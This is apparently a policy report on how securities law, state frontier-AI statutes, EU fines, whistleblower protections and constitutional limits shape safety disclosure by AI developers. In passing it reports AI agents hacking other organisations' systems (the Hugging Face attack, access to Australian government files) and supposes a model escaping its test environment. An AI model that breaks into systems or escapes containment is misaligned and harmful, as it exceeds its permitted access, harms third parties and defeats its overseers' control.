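The SEC now wants to persuade companies to go public by reducing the duties of listed companies. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, wants to reverse the fall in their number, from about 7,800 in 1997 to 4,700, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). The law firm expects some final rules in early 2027 but doubts that they would all survive a change of president.

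Uyeda (2026), in *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda on Investor Choice and the Limits of SEC*, argues that the rules that followed the Enron scandal helped turn public offerings from a way to raise capital into a way for insiders to sell their shares. His fellow commissioner Hester Peirce (2026), in *Remarks by Commissioner Peirce on Private Secondaries in Capital Markets*, says companies have a different reason to stay private, because investors can increasingly sell their stakes without a public offering. If she is right, lighter reporting duties alone may not persuade a developer that can raise billions privately to go public.

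In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies replace quarterly reports with half-yearly ones on a new Form 10-S. The form would require the same types of information as the quarterly report (Cohen, Downes and colleagues, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). Under this system, Anthropic's change from an operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third might not have been visible until its annual report. Accounting professors at the Wharton School argue in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harm.

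British experience also gives little reason to expect a large benefit. Britain introduced compulsory quarterly reports in 2007 and dropped them in 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (2017) that neither change had a noticeable effect on companies' investment.

Another proposal from May 2026 would exempt about 81% of reporting companies from some requirements, including an auditor's opinion on internal controls. Most of these companies are small, and together they account for only 6.5% of the value of shares in public hands, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. But every newly public company, whatever its size, would also get five years of lighter requirements, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC's Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026). If the SEC adopts the proposal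 unchanged and applies it to companies that have already listed, Anthropic might not need an auditor's opinion on its controls until late 2031.

### Would reports to investors reveal safety problems?

Reports to investors can reveal safety-related facts that affect a company's finances. Anthropic's filings, for example, included two figures missing from its safety reports: its revenue from customers who broke its rules and the size of its computing commitments.

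But even under the AI item that Strauss and colleagues propose, OpenAI might not have had to report that its agent had opened Australian government files, since this did not obviously affect its sales or operations. The Hugging Face attack is a stronger case for disclosure because it led California to sue. But OpenAI could have argued at first that the attack was not material, and the public would have had to wait for a report until the consequences became clearer.

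Congress has sometimes required companies to include safety facts in investor reports whether or not those facts are material. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, it made reporting companies that operate mines list deaths and serious safety violations at those mines. The companies must also file a Form 8-K within four business days if a federal inspector orders people out of a mine because of imminent danger.

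The government already published mine safety records when a new rule required reporting companies to repeat them in their financial reports, so researchers could test whether the repetition made a difference. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines owned by reporting companies with other mines in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017). Under the rule, injuries fell by 13% and citations for violations by 11% at the reporting companies' mines, relative to the others. Productivity fell by about 0.9%.

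A similar rule could require AI developers to list every case in which a model entered another organization's systems without permission, whether or not the incident cost the developer anything. This would conflict with Atkins's view that materiality should be the only standard for disclosure. It would also be harder to enforce than the mining rule, because federal inspectors write the citations that mining companies must list. An AI developer would have to find its own incidents, so the developer with the weakest monitoring might report the fewest.

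## What happens to a company that withholds or misstates information?

A developer that has to find its own incidents can hide them before anyone else learns of them. If it hides one or publishes a false account of its safeguards, the American states with frontier AI laws can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation, and the European Union can fine it far more.

The American entries in this table come from the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315. The EU entries come from Article 101 of the AI Act.

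| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Main violations | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, ignoring the developer's own safety framework | As in California | As in California, plus failing to get the required audit | Breaking the act's duties, giving wrong or incomplete answers to a formal request, refusing access to a model |
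| Who acts | Attorney general, through a court | Attorney general, through a court | Attorney general, through a court | European Commission; the company can appeal to the EU's courts |

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York first set its maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these fines. A company hacked by a model can't sue under these laws itself.

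California's SB 53 forbids every frontier developer to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but its fines apply only to large developers. If Safe Superintelligence has less than $500 million in revenue, the state could not fine it under SB 53 for breaking this rule and would have to use a more general consumer law.

### Twelve minutes of revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). That is about $1 million every 12 minutes.

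A fine deters a company if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains from the violation. Suppose skipping a risk assessment lets Anthropic release a model two weeks early, and the model raises revenue by 5%. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so it would earn an extra $129 million in revenue over the two weeks. If a tenth of that were profit, the company would gain about $13 million. If the state had a one in four chance of discovering the violation and winning in court, the expected penalty from a $1 million fine would be $250,000. The maximum fine would have to be about $52 million to offset the gain.

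The EU's maximum fine is high enough in this example, but it is small for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, so the most the Commission could fine it in 2026 is about $138 million, or 0.4% of its revenue for the first nine months of that year.

If the Commission waited until 2027, the maximum fine would rise to about $1.5 billion, even if Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matched its third-quarter revenue. This assumes that the "preceding" year is the one before the decision, as in EU competition cases. A maximum based on the latest four quarters would reflect growth better. For a developer with little revenue, the law could base the maximum on the money the developer has raised.

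### Enforcement so far

No fine under these laws appears to have become public by early December 2026. The European Commission had sent its first requests for information and was looking into the summer's hacks. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct violations than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

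Some researchers and civil-society groups want the Commission to use its penalties early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, as Soares reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Early penalties would provoke political opposition. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

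California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. News reports on the suit do not mention a claim under SB 53, whose definition of a reportable incident probably doesn't cover the attack.

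The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. But California courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A developer could therefore owe far more under an old consumer law than under SB 53.

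Bonta also wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

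California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested this claim. In the EU, an incomplete answer to a formal request about a model can itself lead to a fine, according to Mondaq, whereas California has to ask a judge to enforce its subpoena.

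California officials have a financial reason to go easy on these companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, and said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

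### Why silence is usually safer

The anti-fraud rules for private share sales come mainly from the SEC's Rule 10b-5. Investors who sue under it must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about a material fact. A court sentenced Elizabeth Holmes to more than 11 years in prison for defrauding investors in Theranos, a private blood-testing company. In 2025, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping app, with telling investors that AI was completing purchases when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

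Laws against deceptive practices protect customers even if they own no shares. If a developer advertises safeguards it doesn't have, the FTC or a state can sue. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an FTC order from 2012.

These laws punish false statements and half-truths much more readily than silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that investors can sue over an omission under Rule 10b-5(b) only if the omission made a statement misleading.

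Suppose again that a model escaped its test environment in four out of a hundred runs. A developer that announced "our test environment contained the model" would have made a false statement. If it wrote only "we take safety seriously", a court would probably find this too vague to mislead anyone. If it published nothing, and no law required a report, there would be no statement to sue over. The developer's lawyers would therefore have good reason to recommend silence or vagueness.

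California has sued OpenAI. The attorney general's office says the company assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight. Without those assurances, the state would have less evidence of deception, though it could still argue that the testing was a public nuisance.

When a company has a duty to report information, withholding it is also a violation. Investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out a material fact the law requires, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a model without summarizing its risk assessments can be fined. But a required "summary" can still be vague, and SB 53 excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A fixed question, such as how many times a model left its test environment, would be harder to evade.

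### How violations come to light

Victims can reveal a violation, as Hugging Face did when it disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the attackers. Watchdogs can compare a developer's actions with its published framework. But a skipped safety test has no immediate victim and may leave no public trace, so employees are often the only people who know about it.

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. Hiding a safety problem differs from financial fraud, but both usually leave evidence inside the company.

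Engineers, contractors and other people who work with a developer can report anonymously to the EU's AI Office and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security. Businesses that build products on a developer's model can also complain. The complaints form for the general public does not cover violations of the rules on general-purpose models.

### Who protects the employee who reports?

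SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if they are mistaken, as long as they had reasonable cause for their belief.

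If such an employee sues over a dismissal, they must first show that the report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This rule strongly protects the people it covers, but an accountant who discovered a false safety report would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 doesn't protect leaks to journalists or offer whistleblowers rewards.

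Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee every month on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. In a small safety team, managers might guess who wrote an anonymous report. Illinois will have nearly identical rules from January 2027.

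Federal protection for whistleblowers depends partly on whether their employer is a reporting company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of reporting companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor or the government. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public, but OpenAI's staff don't have it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers private companies too, and offers rewards, but only for people who report possible securities violations to the SEC. An OpenAI engineer who reported a dangerous but lawful experiment might have no federal protection at all.

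The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close much of this gap. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, even if no law had been broken, and companies could not make them sign away this protection. The bill does not appear to have come to a vote. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

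Confidentiality agreements can silence staff even when the law protects them. OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned, but dropped the practice after it became public in May 2024. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements also required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such reports.

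The SEC forbids such restrictions at private companies too. In 2023, it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards. The SEC does not appear to have announced a case against OpenAI.

### Pressure that needs no fine

**Government purchasing.** Agencies could refuse to buy from a developer that had not filed its safety reports. In 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For Anthropic, that maximum is now about 0.6% of nine-month revenue. The greater threat is the False Claims Act, under which a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment can owe three times the government's loss, and whistleblowers receive a share of the money recovered. Raytheon and another company paid $8.4 million in 2025 to settle claims about weak cybersecurity,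 and a former Raytheon engineering director received $1.5 million of it. Purchasing rules would fail if an agency needed a model too much to give it up, or if officials used the rules to punish a company over an unrelated dispute.

An insurer can demand test results before it covers a developer, and charge more if the results are poor. But insurers seem to be avoiding much of this risk. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophe might be uninsurable and that the company may be unable to get some AI coverage "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all".

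OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks in 2025, though Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that sources disputed the figure. The company also considered setting aside investors' money or creating its own insurer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*. Either option would remove the outside insurer who might have asked difficult questions. A law could require a minimum amount of outside coverage, as federal law does for nuclear reactors, but no more than insurers are willing to sell.

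**Lenders and investors.** A loan agreement could treat a false safety report as a default, which might let the lender demand repayment. That could cost a developer billions. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slow growth could increase the risk of defaults under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit. Investors can impose conditions too. In 2025, SoftBank reserved the right to halve a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. SoftBank used this power to protect its investment, and lenders would probably do the same. They could also privately waive a safety condition if enforcing it threatened their money.

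Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and finance chief of a reporting company must personally certify the accuracy of its financial reports. Executives who knowingly certify a false report face up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if they do so willfully. Requiring the same certification for safety reports would cost the company little and give executives a personal reason to ask their staff for evidence. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the executive knew the report was false. In 2005, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former head of HealthSouth and the first chief executive tried under the act, although several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

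From 2027, New York and Illinois will forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in those states without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers names, addresses, contacts and owners of 5% or more, but not safety tests. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the specific penalty for ignoring New York's rule is $1,000 a day. Illinois charges the same amount, which is less than Anthropic's revenue per second.

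A stricter rule would stop a developer from releasing a model until a regulator had confirmed that its safety report was complete. Securities law similarly prevents a company from completing a public sale of shares until its registration takes effect. A two-week delay to the model in the earlier example would cost Anthropic $129 million in revenue, so the company would have a strong reason to file on time.

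Like CAISI's proposed evaluations, this check could become a formality, and an understaffed office could delay safe models for months. The check would also not cover models used only internally, such as the one at OpenAI that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Covering such models would require developers to file before giving them internet access or letting them run unsupervised for long periods.

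## What legal limits would a disclosure mandate face in the United States?

A developer could challenge almost any new reporting duty in court. The Constitution requires the government to pay for trade secrets it takes and limits the government's power to make a company speak. Both limits apply to Congress and the states. State mandates face a further limit because Congress can override them.

### Can the government make a company reveal its secrets?

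A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about its pesticides to get permission to sell them, and a later law let the agency disclose much of the data.

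The result depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed it for trade secrets, so publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking that required compensation. After 1978, Monsanto submitted data in return for permission to sell, knowing the agency might publish it, so it had no claim. The Court also refused to stop publication, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterward.

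This suggests that a disclosure law is safest if it gives developers clear notice and covers only later models. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers, the Supreme Court read *Monsanto* narrowly. It treated permission to sell a hazardous product, such as a pesticide, as a benefit for which the government can demand information, but said that selling ordinary produce is not. A developer and the government would therefore dispute whether a model is more like raisins or pesticides. The government's comparison is stronger for a report on whether a model can help make a weapon than for a description of a chatbot's training data.

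A disclosure law can fail in court even when the product is dangerous. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to tell the state each brand's ingredients, which the state could publish.

Redaction and confidential reporting avoid much of this problem. A secret keeps its value if the developer can redact it from published documents, as SB 53 allows, or if only a regulator sees it. If the regulator promised confidentiality and then published the secret, the developer would have a strong claim for compensation under *Monsanto*.

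### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, notes that the law applies to companies of any size. The summary must cover 12 subjects, including the sources or owners of the data and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. The law doesn't define how much detail is enough or explain how to protect trade secrets.

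OpenAI and Anthropic both addressed all 12 subjects but named no dataset or source, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). They listed broad categories such as public information, data from partners, user data and synthetic data, and said the material might include copyrighted work. Anthropic added that it collects public data with a general-purpose web crawler. An author could not tell from these summaries whether either company had used a particular book.

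xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Besides the takings claim, xAI argued that the law unconstitutionally compelled speech and was too vague.

In early March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* overstates the decision by calling it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

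The other developers' summaries weaken xAI's takings claim. If descriptions as general as theirs satisfy the law, xAI can comply without revealing much of value. But nobody has established that such descriptions are enough. If California demanded the names of datasets, the claim would become much stronger. A law that listed exactly what developers had to publish, and let them give sensitive details only to a regulator, would be easier to defend and more informative.

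### When does a reporting duty violate free speech?

The First Amendment protects a company's choice to stay silent as well as its choice to speak, but courts allow many disclosure requirements under a lenient test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). In that case, an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the ad to mention those costs.

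Under *Zauderer*, the government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it offers, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome. Other compelled commercial speech usually faces a harder test, under which the requirement must directly serve a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to compelled speech that isn't commercial. Few laws pass this test, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

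The level of scrutiny decided the outcome of *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit concluded that these reports were probably not commercial speech, because they made companies take positions on disputed political subjects. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and blocked that part of the law. The court suggested less intrusive options, such as requiring a company to disclose whether it moderated certain categories without making it define them.

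The ruling concerned only the reports on categories of content, and California kept the duty to post terms of service when it settled the case in 2025. Perault, who cites the case to argue against AI disclosure laws, gives the impression that the ruling also ended the posting duty.

A similar distinction decided the conflict-minerals case, *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. Congress had told the SEC to make reporting companies investigate whether minerals in their products financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies that could not rule this out had to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government could not force companies to make this statement, and it ruled the same way on rehearing in 2015. The court left most of the duty to investigate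 and report in place.

The SEC should therefore be able to require a factual account of an AI incident more easily than a statement that the developer's product is "unsafe". The table gives estimates of the legal risk for several possible duties.

| Duty | Risk of losing a free-speech case | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts and names of controlling owners | Low | Factual information of a kind that companies have long had to report |
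| Number of times a model entered another system without permission | Low | A count under a fixed definition |
| Results of specified safety tests | Low to moderate | Factual, though a developer might dispute what a test proves |
| A safety framework | Moderate | Easy to defend if the document already exists, harder if the law dictates its opinions |
| An opinion on the chance of catastrophe | High | A prediction on which experts disagree |

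Courts can block a disclosure law, even one about health, when the science behind it is disputed. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about whether it causes cancer. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk vary much more widely, so a required warning about that risk could face the same challenge.

The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments that SB 53 requires fall between fact and opinion. California could argue that a developer is only reporting the results of its assessment of its own product. The developer could reply that the state made it carry out the assessment and form the opinion. California would have a stronger case for requiring developers to report tests, results and safeguards than for requiring a general judgment on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

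### Does it matter who receives the report?

The free-speech problem remains even when companies send their reports only to a regulator. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful material, even though the companies would have submitted the assessments to the state confidentially. Perault cites this ruling to argue that requiring confidential AI risk reports could also be unconstitutional.

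The ruling is a real obstacle, but the comparison is imperfect. California was asking companies to judge which lawful speech could harm children and to plan how to limit their exposure to it. Reporting that a model had stolen a password doesn't require the developer to judge anyone's speech. Keeping reports confidential could also help show that a law went no further than necessary, if the state could keep the information safe. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state their major donors' names. The state had accidentally posted almost 2,000 confidential donor forms online.

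A free-speech challenge would be harder to bring against an audit of existing test logs, because the audit does not make the developer write an opinion. The developer might instead rely on the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that before police can punish a hotel for refusing to show its guest records, the hotel must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. A compulsory audit law could give developers the same chance through a quick hearing.

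Requiring a developer to post its auditor's report on its own website raises a separate free-speech question. If the report is critical, the developer could argue that the law makes it spread someone else's opinion. A state could avoid most of this argument by posting the report itself.

### What has the federal government done to state AI laws?

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws by passing a statute, which a president cannot do by executive order alone. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

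On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify those laws, including any whose reporting duties might violate the First Amendment, but it missed the deadline, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

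The Justice Department has sided with xAI against two state AI laws, neither of which deals with safety reports from frontier developers. Both sued over Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before a court could rule (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In August, the department supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

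Federal pressure can stop a state bill without a lawsuit. In February 2026, the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

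In October, a new Super Intelligence Task Force took over the earlier litigation task force's work and will coordinate the Justice Department's civil lawsuits on advanced AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The FTC has proposed a policy statement that a state law like Colorado's is invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. The statement would explain the agency's view, but a court would still have to find an actual conflict with federal law.

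Without a federal statute, the federal government can also argue that state AI laws place too heavy a burden on interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

### Which state duties would survive the federal bills?

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have produced the main proposals. They released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 and introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The table compares the proposals' likely effects on state law.

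| State law | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports and incident reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Federal rules take over | Federal rules take over | Survive if more protective |
| Illinois's compulsory audits | Federal rules take over | Federal rules take over | Survive if more protective |
| SB 53's whistleblower protections | Federal rules take over | Probably survive | Probably survive |
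| AB 2013's training-data summaries | End | Probably survive | Probably survive |
| General consumer, nuisance and product-liability laws | Survive | Survive | Probably survive |

California could therefore probably continue its consumer-law and nuisance case against OpenAI under any of the three. The attorney general's agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit should also survive, because it rests on general charity law.

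The July bill would bar "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A state might argue that its existing law is not "new", but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. Congress could avoid a lawsuit over this by naming those laws in the bill.

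Losing the state laws would not necessarily weaken reporting. According to that summary, the July bill lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident without SB 53's requirement that someone be killed or injured, so the Hugging Face attack might have qualified. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce the rules. But the bill's tier for large developers covers only companies with more than $50 million in revenue as well as $1 billion in AI spending, so Safe Superintelligence could still avoid the audits and much of the reporting.

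The technology industry argues that companies need one national standard because state rules can conflict. This concern is reasonable for AI laws in general but less serious for the three frontier laws, which cover a few rich companies and overlap heavily. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for federal AI rules that would leave state laws in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

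The November revision would set a federal minimum and let states go further, but courts might struggle to decide which law is more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline, for example, starts when the developer finds that an incident occurred. A federal deadline of five days from the first warning could fall before or after New York's, depending on how long the investigation took. Congress could avoid many of these disputes by letting states add any duty that a developer can meet without breaking the federal rules.

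According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need votes from at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him.
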